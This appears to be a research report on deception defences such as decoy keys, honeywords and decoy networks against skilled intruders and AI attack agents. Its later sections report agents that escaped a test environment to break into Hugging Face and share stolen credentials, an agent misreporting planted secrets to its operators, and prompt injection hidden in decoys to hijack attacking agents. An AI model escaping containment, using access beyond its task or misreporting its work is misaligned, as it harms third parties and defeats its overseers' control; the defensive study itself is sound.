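Some people have tried to recognize false cloud keys, but Thinkst argues that this matters only if an intruder can do it without raising the alarm. Using a key to test it usually leaves a record, so an intruder who discovers the trap that way has already triggered it. However, some Amazon services did not log their use, and a few of those once returned information about the account behind the key, so an intruder could use them to check a key in secret.

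Thinkst responded by also checking Amazon's report of when each key was last used. If the report shows a use that the ordinary logs missed, Thinkst sends an alert. The report can be up to four hours old and does not include the intruder's address. But an alert that comes only from this check strongly suggests a careful intruder, because it means somebody used the key through one of the few unlogged routes.

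The second check depends on somebody using the key. In *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, Ayrey (2024) announced that TruffleHog, a tool that searches files for passwords and keys, could recognize many of Thinkst's free decoy keys from their text alone, without contacting Amazon. Ayrey said the feature was added because organizations looking for their own exposed keys kept triggering the decoys. He acknowledged that it also helps attackers avoid the decoys, but argued that attackers would have discovered the method anyway.

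The feature does not cover the keys that Thinkst sells or those that organizations host themselves. As a result, an intruder at Grafana Labs set off one of the company's paid tokens in 2025 while using TruffleHog to test stolen keys. An organization worried about state intruders should therefore assume that such intruders can recognize any free, widely used token.

Temporary credentials can also make decoys convincing. According to Tracebit, which sells decoys, an Amazon account can have at most 10,000 active long-term keys but an effectively unlimited number of temporary ones, which last up to 36 hours. In an organization that has switched to temporary credentials, a long-term key would look out of place. Temporary decoys would fit in better, but the defender has to replace them every day or two.

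### Honeywords

Researchers have measured intruders' ability to recognize decoys most carefully for false passwords. An intruder may be able to tell the invented usernames of false accounts from real ones, so *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed giving every real account several passwords, only one of which is genuine. The false ones are called honeywords.

Websites and companies normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that a computer can easily produce but cannot directly reverse. A thief who steals the file can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. Under the proposal, the file contains the hash of each user's real password and the hashes of 19 honeywords. A thief who cracks all 20 still has to choose which one to use.

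A separate computer, the "honeychecker," stores the position of each user's real password in the list, as a number from 1 to 20. The login server does not store this number. When somebody tries to log in, the server finds the matching hash and sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. The organization can then lock the account, make everyone change their password, or let the intruder into a honeypot and watch. Someone who steals only the honeychecker's data gets no passwords. Juels and Rivest suggest running the two computers on different operating systems or under different administrators, so that an intruder is less likely to compromise both.

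If the 20 passwords look equally likely, a thief has a 5 percent chance of choosing the right one and a 95 percent chance of raising the alarm. Juels and Rivest call a method that achieves this "perfectly flat." This is difficult because people do not choose passwords at random. One of Juels and Rivest's methods replaces the last few characters of the real password with random ones of the same type. It might turn "trustno1" into "trustyp0" and "trustmi7," and most people could guess which of the three a person chose.

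Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, tested the four main methods in the proposal on ten collections of leaked passwords, 104 million in all. They ranked each user's 20 candidates by how common or likely they were and guessed the top one. The table gives the chance that this single guess was right.

| Attacker | Chance of picking the real password |
|---|---|
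| Ideal case, all 20 equally likely | 5% |
| Basic attacker with leaked passwords from elsewhere | 29–33% |
| Attacker with advanced models of how people choose passwords | 34–49% |
| Attacker who also knows the user's name, birthday or similar details | 57–68% |

An attacker can do better still by starting with the easiest accounts. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used half of the leaked passwords from a Chinese shopping site to attack the other half. Their simplest method found at least 615,664 real passwords among 8.1 million accounts before making 10,000 wrong guesses. With perfect honeywords, it would have found about 526. This test favored the attacker, who would not usually have half of the target site's passwords. They defend the choice by noting that some sites have leaked passwords more than once and that a thief can often find data from a similar site.

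Honeywords are still useful despite these results, because an attacker who tries many accounts will probably set off an alarm. At the worst rate in the table, a 68 percent chance of each guess being right, an attacker who makes one guess on each of five typical accounts has about a 15 percent chance of getting all five right (0.68⁵). Juels and Rivest similarly said that even a 25 percent chance of catching each guess could reveal the large-scale use of a stolen password file. Honeywords are much weaker against a state group that wants one particular administrator's account and has researched that person.

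Later studies found further problems. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, considered an attacker who knows users' passwords from other sites. When people chose their own passwords, no existing method both caught such an attacker often enough and avoided false alarms. When a password manager generated the passwords, only honeywords from the same generator were convincing. Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword*, pointed out that tests against particular attackers can overestimate security, because someone may later find a better attack. They instead calculated what the strongest theoretically possible attacker could do.

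Juels and Rivest also assume that the thief steals the password file but does not stay on the system and watch new passwords arrive. For APTs, this limit matters more than any of the percentages above. The login filter in the BRICKSTORM intrusions could capture passwords as administrators typed them, and an intruder who has the real password does not need to pick it out from 20 candidates.

Organizations also cannot easily buy honeyword systems. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that no major authentication platform had adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research. They blame unsolved problems with making honeywords convincing and reliable and fitting them into existing systems. A dormant decoy account is less sophisticated, but administrators can create one with software they already have.

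### Risks and upkeep

A decoy can make a network less secure. An intruder who takes over a badly isolated honeypot gains another machine to work from, and a decoy account with real permissions gives a way in to anyone who guesses its password. The NCSC ran a pilot with 121 UK organizations and 14 suppliers of deception products. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it concluded that badly configured tools may miss threats, create a false sense of security and help intruders get into a network. It also found that the tools need constant adjustment and regular updates.

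Some of that work comes from changes in other companies' products. In *MC797115* (2024), Microsoft told customers that it would retire a ready-made alert for one way of looking up decoy accounts. Customers who wanted to keep detecting those lookups had to write their own searches. An organization that missed the notice would have kept its decoy accounts but lost one of their alerts.

Staff also set off decoys by accident. Before Grafana Labs announced its tokens, several employees triggered them while looking around. The security team asked them why they had opened the credentials and quickly closed the alerts. Announcing the tokens reduces such accidents, but it also warns dishonest employees and may tip off an intruder who reads internal messages. Microsoft's *Deceptive Defense* suggests notifying only some users as a compromise. An organization could also tell employees that decoys exist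 but not where they are.

A broken decoy is hard to notice because a working one also rarely raises an alert. Grafana Labs warns that defenders can no longer monitor their tokens if the monitoring system fails or an intruder takes it over. It recommends triggering a few tokens after deployment to check that the alerts reach somebody.

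## Evidence on decoys against skilled human intruders

### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes a two-day experiment in which more than 130 professional red-team members attacked a test network. Red teams are specialists whom organizations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the results from the first day.

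The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Two groups attacked a network with decoys, and two attacked a network without them. In each pair, only one group read a notice that "there may be deception on the network". This let the researchers separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of expecting them.

Each participant worked on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. For two of the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but ignored everything else, so every exploit against them failed. Ferguson-Walter explains in her later review of the experiments that the team considered replacing half of the real machines with decoys, which would have kept the total at 50, but added decoys instead because organizations do the same. Participants who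 faced decoys therefore had twice as many machines to examine in the same time.

The researchers told participants to act as an APT that already had a foothold, and to gather as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations. Participants worked alone on standard laptops for one day. The researchers recorded their keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and asked them to report discoveries in a chat program. The analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants, because the researchers excluded two sessions, one with data problems and one that started late, and a participant who did not meet the selection criteria.

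The table gives the main results. EternalBlue is a well-known exploit for a Windows file-sharing flaw that the researchers deliberately left unpatched on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each participant reported (mean) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
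| Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines (mean) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken, in total | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

Participants made less progress when decoys were present, and the least when they had also read the warning. They also sent 25 percent less data to real machines when there were decoys. Once participants had broken into a real machine, they could use an administrator account to spread further. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 53 percent tried to use the account, compared with 25 percent in the group with both.

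Participants seem to have had great difficulty telling decoys from real machines. Of their commands that contained a machine's address, 52 percent contained a decoy's, about what random choice would produce, since half of the machines were decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

### How strong the statistics are

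The evidence for each individual difference is weaker than the averages suggest. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the decoys had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Networks with and without decoys differed significantly in reported exploits (p = .011) and in data sent to real machines (p = .022). Participants also typed less when there were decoys, but that result is only just significant (p = .047). The reduction in file theft is not significant (p = .055), although the paper's discussion describes it as significant.

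At least two of the published p-values also appear to be wrong. For the administrator account, the paper reports .0034, but the test result beside it corresponds to about .034. For commands aimed at real machines, it reports "less than .01", but the test result corresponds to about .03. Both differences are still significant at the usual .05 level.

A larger concern is the number of comparisons. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared several combinations of groups on many measures and, for lack of space, left out the results that were not significant. With enough comparisons, some p-values will fall below .05 by chance. The paper lists nine measures as evidence that deception impedes attackers. A strict correction for nine tests requires a p-value below about .006 (.05 ÷ 9). With the two apparent errors corrected, none of the comparisons between networks with and without decoys meets this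 standard. The standard is probably too strict, because the measures are related and all point the same way, but nine related measures of the same people are much less convincing than nine separate experiments.

Ferguson-Walter's review overstates the effect when it says that successful uses of EternalBlue fell by 65 percent with decoys present. The counts in the 2021 paper work out to 5.3 success messages per participant without decoys and 3.4 with them, a fall of about 35 percent. The 65 percent seems to be the share that remained. The paper found no statistically significant difference between the groups in these messages.

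### Detection and delay

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. The first alert came after about 12 minutes on average for those who had read the warning and 21 minutes for those who had not. This is the study's most encouraging result for an organization that assumes a breach, because the decoys could have revealed every one of these attackers early.

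But the network made detection easy. Any packet sent to a decoy counted as an alert, and half of the machines were decoys. Someone who contacted three machines at random would reach at least one decoy 88 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent on the network in the earlier example, where 10 of the 200 machines were decoys. The participants also scanned widely, and even those without a warning set off an average of more than 12,000 of the most minor alerts each. An intruder who moves between a few important servers with valid passwords, as the operators did in CISA's BRICKSTORM case, would touch far fewer machines.

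The evidence that decoys slow intruders down is harder to apply to an APT. Participants had one day, so time spent on decoys reduced what they could achieve. Losing a day matters less to an intruder who expects to stay for months. Participants who had read the warning took 46 minutes longer to aim an attack at their first real machine, and even this difference was not significant (p = .072). A delay of that size helps if defenders are already responding to an alert, but otherwise hardly matters against an intruder who stays for 393 days.

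The study had no live defenders, so it could not show whether anyone would have responded in time. Participants also faced no consequences if an alert exposed them. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that this and the short deadline probably made many of them more aggressive.

### Red-team members and state operators

A major strength of the study is that its participants were professionals, whereas many earlier experiments used students or people recruited online. On average, the red-team members had about eight years of experience in security, including four in breaking into networks, but they rated their skill at this at only 2.9 out of 5. They had more experience of scanning and mapping networks than of some later stages of an attack, and were only moderately involved in imitating persistent adversaries in their normal work.

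The conditions also differed from the participants' usual work. Each participant had to do everything alone, but more than 70 percent normally worked in teams, and only 12 percent said a typical job lasted one or two days. All the participants came from US companies, and Ferguson-Walter cautions that people from other cultures or those who break in illegally may behave differently. State groups can also specialize, with one person who finds a way in and another who knows the victim's industry.

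It is unclear whether better decoys would change the results much. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that their simple decoys give a lower bound on the benefit, because more realistic ones should be harder to recognize and waste more of an attacker's time. This is plausible for an attacker with one day, but one with several weeks might notice that half of the machines answer scans and do nothing else. Defenders would then need more realistic decoys just to get the same result.

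Most of the experiment's sessions took place in 2017, and attackers' tools and familiarity with decoys have changed since then. Ferguson-Walter wants to repeat parts of the study for this reason.

### The smaller experiments

Before Tularosa, Ferguson-Walter and her colleagues studied one three-person red team on a working research network. The team attacked the network four times, about six months apart, and explained its thinking aloud.

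In the first round, the team did not know about the decoys and aimed most of its exploits at them. When these failed, its members blamed their typing or their tools before they doubted the machines. In the second round, the researchers told the team that decoys were present. Its members became more cautious and avoided the old Windows XP machines in favor of Windows 7, but this did not help because there were decoys of both kinds.

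In the third round, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a long time looking for them, confidently labeled some real machines as fakes, and never concluded that the whole network was real.

The fourth round probably most resembles an attack by an APT that has researched its target. The researchers gave the team the decoy product's user guide and marketing material, which a state group could obtain by buying the product or stealing the documents from a customer. The members still found decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert and avoided detection. To do this, they had to use slower, older methods and refrain from sending packets on the network.

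These results come from three people, with no comparison group, so they are suggestive at best. The team also learned from each round, so the later rounds do not show how a newcomer would behave.

The separate Moonraker study tested deception inside the computer. Software intercepted certain commands and returned false results, so attackers could receive misleading information even on a real machine. The participants were computer specialists taking a red-team methods class. They did not know about the deception and had to complete six kinds of action in sequence. Fewer people finished the task when deception was present, and those who did took longer. They also spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real hosts.

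Ferguson-Walter describes this as replicating the impact of deception. The different technique and participants strengthen the case that deception can confuse people who do not expect it. But she was also one of the Moonraker researchers and leads the National Security Agency's research on deception for defense. A replication by researchers who had no part in the earlier work would be more persuasive.

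### The British trials

The NCSC's pilot with 121 organizations moved from test networks to working ones. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the center set out three questions when it announced the program: how well deception helps to discover intruders already hidden in a network, how well it keeps discovering new ones, and whether attackers change their behavior when they know such defenses are in use nationally. These are the right questions for deciding whether decoys work against APTs.

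ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that the NCSC's pilot included 10 product trials, in settings from cloud services to the computers that run industrial equipment. Most of the organizations thought deception could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of threat. However, the NCSC found a lack of "outcome-based metrics", meaning measures of results such as how many intrusions the decoys revealed. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of intruders caught or missed, the rate of false alarms, or a comparison with organizations that had no decoys.

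An organization's opinion of its decoys is weak evidence that they work. A year without alerts may mean that there was no intruder, that an intruder avoided the decoys, or that the alerts were broken. An organization that assumes there was no intruder gets the false sense of security that the NCSC warns of.

The trials also covered very different defenses. When the NCSC first asked for evidence, Greenberg reported that its definition of deception includes tripwires, honeypots and "breadcrumbs" (clues that lead an intruder toward a decoy). A buyer could not tell from a favorable verdict on the whole group which of these to choose. The NCSC also found that suppliers use inconsistent terms, which makes products hard to compare, and that many organizations do not know where to start.

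*Beyond the Perimeter*, a post by Horizon3.ai, which took part in the program and sells security products, calls the trials "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The published findings support a more modest claim, that organizations can deploy decoys in many kinds of system and that mistakes in setting them up can be serious.

A future trial of this size would also have trouble measuring detection directly, because serious intrusions are rare. If 10 percent of organizations face a state intruder each year, 121 organizations would have about 12 intrusions, with about 6 in the half that has decoys and 6 in the half that doesn't. Even if decoys doubled the number of intruders caught from two to four, the difference could easily be due to chance. Hiring red teams to attack the organizations without warning their security staff would produce many more tests in the same time. Red teams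 are still not state operators, but their attacks would test real alarms and responses.

Good measurements are also lacking outside Britain. Kahlhofer and Krieger write in *Beyond Guesswork* (2026) that basic methods for measuring how well deception works remain underdeveloped. In 2022, Ferguson-Walter noted that there was no standard test for deception products and little public evidence about any particular one. She suggested that suppliers have little to gain from publishing test results, which could hurt sales, and that customers do not ask for them.

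In September 2026, CISA published its first guidance on deploying decoys, which advises operators of critical infrastructure to use decoys and honeytokens as a cheap way to detect and distract intruders (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). This advice can be reasonable despite the limited evidence, because a cheap honeytoken does not have to catch many intruders to be worthwhile.

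### Reported catches

Reports of real catches show that decoys can work outside experiments, but they rarely show how often. The Grafana Labs case is one of the clearer examples because a particular token raised the alarm when an intruder tested stolen keys. It supports using honeytokens against intruders who try every key they find, but it is weaker evidence about patient state operators, who may be more selective.

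Tracebit's *Canaries in the Wild episode 5* advertises an interview with Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who has used deception for more than 23 years. He says deception caught a criminal group's zero-day after the supplier had spent eight days looking for the cause of the problem without finding it. However, this is Whitehouse's own account, on the website of a company that sells decoys, and the intruders were criminals.

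Ideally, an independent account would come from an investigator who had access to the logs and no product to sell. The investigator would identify the intruder, state which decoy raised the alarm, and explain whether defenders would have discovered the intrusion without it, since a decoy may only confirm what other tools had already detected.

Victims have several reasons not to publish accounts of catching intruders with decoys. Such an account reveals that the organization was breached, and describing how the decoy worked helps other intruders avoid it. An organization that is still watching the intruder will also want to keep quiet. Decoys may therefore succeed against state groups more often than public reports suggest.

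Another bias, the omission of undiscovered intrusions, makes decoys look more effective than they are. Suppose state groups break into 100 organizations that use decoys. In 40 of them, the intruder touches a decoy and defenders respond. In another 20, the intruder avoids the decoys but defenders discover the intrusion another way. The remaining 40 intruders stay hidden. Anyone who studied only the 60 known cases would conclude that decoys caught two-thirds of the intruders (40 ÷ 60), when they caught 40 percent. The most skillful intruders, who matter most to an organization worried about APTs, are also the most likely to be missing from the count.

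### Whether to announce decoys

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 90 percent of the organizations in the NCSC's trials prefer not to advertise their decoys. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers become less confident when they believe a network contains deception.

Tularosa gives the idea some support. Participants who faced decoys and had read the warning made the least progress of the four groups. They attacked an average of 3.4 decoys each, compared with 1.7 for those who had no warning, apparently because many went looking for the deception. One later wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

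The warning may have had a drawback for defenders, though. Of the 30 participants who faced decoys without a warning, 22 tried to log in to one, compared with 11 of the 30 who were warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned participants had made less progress, and found no evidence that they were deliberately avoiding the decoys. The difference could also mean that people who expect a trap are more careful before committing to an attack. In either case, the warned participants set off more minor alerts and fewer serious ones. A defender who ignores minor alerts because ordinary scanning also causes them might therefore notice less of their activity.

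The experiment gives little support to bluffing, in which an organization announces decoys that it doesn't have. Participants who read the warning but faced no decoys reported an average of 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 for those with neither, but the effect of the warning alone was not statistically significant. Some participants blamed deception that did not exist, including one who wrote that the network "was filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy and that the ordinary faults of a real network would make a bluff more convincing. This is possible, and the third round of the earlier case study is consistent with it, but three people's behavior is too little evidence to justify relying on a bluff.

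None of these experiments tested deterrence in the usual sense of persuading an attacker to go elsewhere, because the participants had agreed to attack one network and could not choose an easier one. A criminal who wants money from any victim might leave after reading that a company uses decoys. An APT that wants information held by one organization has much less reason to leave, so a warning could at most make it slower or more hesitant.

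Reading the product's manual helped the three-person team avoid decoys, but knowing that decoys might exist did not. An organization that really has decoys can therefore say so publicly at fairly low risk, but it should keep secret which product it uses, where the decoys are and what triggers an alert.

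## Decoys against intrusions run by AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents can now carry out most of an intrusion without a person choosing each step. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, reports that an agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work autonomously in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The white paper argues for using decoys against AI attackers but does not mention any that helped uncover this campaign.

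Attackers can also use ready-made tools such as ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 that coordinates several agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), citing Google and Microsoft, reports that criminal and espionage groups were using ARTEX by late August and in some cases gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI models can get on practice networks called ranges. One range simulates a corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the news site The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos was the first model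 to complete a range simulating an industrial control system, also in 3 of 10 attempts. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so the results do not show how these models would fare against decoys. AISI is building harder ranges with active defenses.

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

Trying one more machine or password takes an agent very little effort, and many agents can work in parallel. Agents therefore have less reason than people to choose their targets carefully, and should encounter more decoys. If 10 of a network's 200 machines are decoys, an agent that tries 100 machines at random has about a 99.9 percent chance of trying at least one decoy.

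Agents also act on text that the defender controls, such as file names, error messages and web pages. A model may treat some of that text as instructions, and exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. Criminals use prompt injection against companies' AI systems, and researchers have tried it against attackers.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes an early attempt by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, to detect AI agents among attackers. Reworr put deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions for language models on the public internet, and used response times as a further clue to whether a visitor was an agent. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. The count is a poor guide to how common such attackers are now, because an agent that ignored the instructions could have escaped notice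 and the trial took place almost two years before ARTEX appeared.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that hides text in decoy services to disrupt an agent's attack. Its active mode leads the agent to compromise the attacker's own machine. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can tell their agents to avoid known decoys. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) combines three methods: hiding real assets from agents, planting false ones, and setting traps that exploit agents' biases and limited memory. The full tests ran on 11 practice machines from hacking contests, according to the paper's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*.

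Hidden instructions may not stay effective for long. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, points out that AI companies increasingly train their models to resist prompt injection. An ordinary honeytoken doesn't depend on the model following hidden instructions.

### Whether agents take the bait

In an experiment summarized in *Hacking the Hackers*, Horizon3.ai researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 language models the kind of material an intruder collects while exploring a network, such as file lists and web server replies. The models had to mark what they would attack. The researchers then compared 10,962 of these decisions with the answers of 47 human red-team members in an earlier study.

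The models fell for the traps 78.5 percent of the time and the people 37 percent. Even the most cautious model fell for them 61 percent of the time. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked it 73 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10 percent, yet they fell for similar shares of the traps, 73 and 68 percent respectively.

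The models may have marked almost everything that looked exploitable. They correctly identified 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 percent for people, so they marked real weaknesses and traps at nearly the same rate. Marking an item in a questionnaire also carries no risk, whereas an intruder on a real network may be discovered. A questionnaire is not enough to support the company's conclusion that agents are "markedly easier to catch in the act".

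The experiment gives less support to using decoys as a distraction. Decoys made people 22 percent less likely to target a real weakness but had no statistically significant effect on the models. An agent that attacks a decoy can also attack the real target.

Attackers can also make their agents more suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii, an experimental attack agent, correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions included clues, and 19 percent of the time without them. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use their suspicions to decide which machines to skip. This is consistent with the questionnaire, since a model that recognizes a trap may still attack it until told not to. A state group could easily add that instruction.

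### Decoys in the agent's path

An agent that already has a direct route to its goal has no reason to search exhaustively. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model access to a mock records service where a debugging page leaked a real key to the records. In both sessions that had decoys elsewhere on the service, the model read the key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

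Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model. The model exported the records in all 20 sessions in which the page leaked the real key. It never did so in the 20 sessions in which Ghifiardi had removed the page, or in the 20 in which the page contained a false key instead. The false key exposed the model in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service then cut off its access. Removing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, but the decoy also revealed the intruder. The detection rate is probably close to a best case, because the task told the model which pages to visit. Both models were also far weaker than the ones AISI tested.

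Roh and colleagues used stronger attackers and a more elaborate defense. Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predicted where an intruder would probe, and planned false pages and credentials. During the attack, a simpler program watched the incoming requests. When the intruder touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, the program sent all of the intruder's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so a working exploit would then break into the copy.

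The attackers were Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each application had a publicly known flaw, but the attackers weren't told what it was. The table shows how many real applications they compromised.

| Attacker and targets | No defense | Decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

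These are large reductions, but only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the original applications were valid, and the analysis uses one run per application in each condition. ARTEX's exploits still worked on the isolated copy in 14 of the 40 cases and 12 of the 20, so the defense often diverted a successful attack to the copy without stopping it.

The decoys' contribution is less clear. In the 51 valid defended runs, the defense identified ARTEX through a decoy or false page 23 times and through an attack on a predicted weak point the other 28 times. The second method is closer to ordinary attack detection. Simply blocking the intruder at that moment might have protected the application just as well, but Roh and colleagues did not test this.

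The rerouting also depends on identifying which requests come from the same intruder. The experiment guaranteed this by giving the attacker its own connection point. On a real website, an attacker could change address and be treated as a new visitor.

Two other systems from 2026 leave the real weakness exposed and depend on the agent preferring the bait. Roh and colleagues report that one of them, AgentTrap, reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. The other, AgentSnare, builds decoys during the attack in response to what the agent does. In its developers' tests, there was no real compromise in three attempts at each of 15 tasks.

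Some agents also pass false information back to their operators. In 110 valid runs, some with additional defenses, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In five of those 30 runs, it called a different item a decoy in its report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so defenders cannot rely on planted secrets to mislead every agent.

An organization's own agents can also use decoys by mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key, but it used the false one from the debugging page and lost its access. Decoys may therefore cause more false alarms in organizations, such as AI laboratories, whose own agents explore their files and try whatever looks useful.

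### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI states that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

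Decoys do not appear to have helped Hugging Face discover the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort through security data, and mentions no honeypot or honeytoken. Its phrase "decoy activity" seems to refer to misleading actions by the attacker.

OpenAI had an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not be stopped. A honeypot could have detected the scan too, but its alarm would have gone to people who already knew about the scan and had judged it acceptable. In July, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until the 19th, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

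Honeytokens might have been more useful inside Hugging Face's network. The agents collected credentials, checked whether they worked and shared them on what Redwood Research (2026) calls an "unsanctioned" message board. A false key on one of the processing workers could have raised an alarm when any agent tried it. This is a plausible guess, but it may not apply to a state group's agents, which would have more reason to avoid attention than agents trying to pass a test.

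The agents' speed would have left little time to act on such an alarm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 2.7 a minute. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 5 to 80 further actions in the 2 to 30 minutes before a warning arrived from one of Thinkst's false cloud keys, and more before anybody read it. The agents also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

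Automatic responses can be much faster. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an intruder logged in to a honeypot, and within about 0.3 seconds the software refused the intruder's next attempt to export records, despite its valid key. But an automatic system can cut off a legitimate user or agent just as quickly. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses, such as suspending a single client for 15 minutes.

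The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived environments and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a route, so suspending a single client would do little against a similar group. Revoking a stolen credential would probably help more, because every agent using it would lose access at once. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that one shared credential belonged to a group with unrestricted administrator rights.

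## Why independently written software fails on the same inputs

Diversity protects an organization only to the extent that different programs have different flaws. The earlier estimate of a 1 percent chance of breaking two nested VPN products assumed that their flaws were unrelated. Researchers have tested that kind of assumption most carefully on accidental mistakes in safety-critical software, where several teams each write a program for the same job, hoping they will not all make the same mistake.

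### One specification, several programs and a vote

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. An organization writes one specification of what the software must do and gives it to several teams, which each write a program without talking to the others. The finished programs all receive the same input, and a separate component called a voter compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the system uses the majority's answer.

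How much running several independently written programs helps depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that knowing one program failed doesn't change the chance that another did. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million (3 × 0.001² − 2 × 0.001³). The method's "fundamental conjecture," as Avizienis called it, is that programs written separately are unlikely to contain similar errors.

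By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on pairs of separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control movable surfaces on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish State Railways signaling system turned the lights red when its two programs produced different outputs. Some supporters of this approach hoped that comparing outputs by vote would reduce the need to test each program thoroughly, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

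### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student had to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depends on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

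Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all the programs on the same one million random inputs and compared the 241 results each produced per input with those of a reference program. They counted any difference as a failure.

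Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, or slightly under 1 percent. On average, a program failed about 700 tests per million.

But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. Their published statistics imply an expected count of about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

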